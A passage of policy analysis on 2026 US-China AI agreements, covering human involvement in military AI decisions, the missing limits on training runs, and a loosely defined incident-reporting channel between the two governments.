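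Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting produced an agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety, but neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one mentions a cap on the size of training runs.

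Testing models before release could still be useful, since a test works the same way whether a company trained the model in Hangzhou or Johor. But testing happens after training, and a company can use a model internally without releasing it.

The incident channel is even less defined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) says public statements don't cover who will staff it or what happens after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that unless agencies can evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China seemed to treat an earlier round of AI talks partly as a way to stabilize relations with the United States.

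American officials could use the channel to warn Beijing about a large Chinese training run in Malaysia, but the two governments would first have to agree that an unreported run in a third country counts as an incident.
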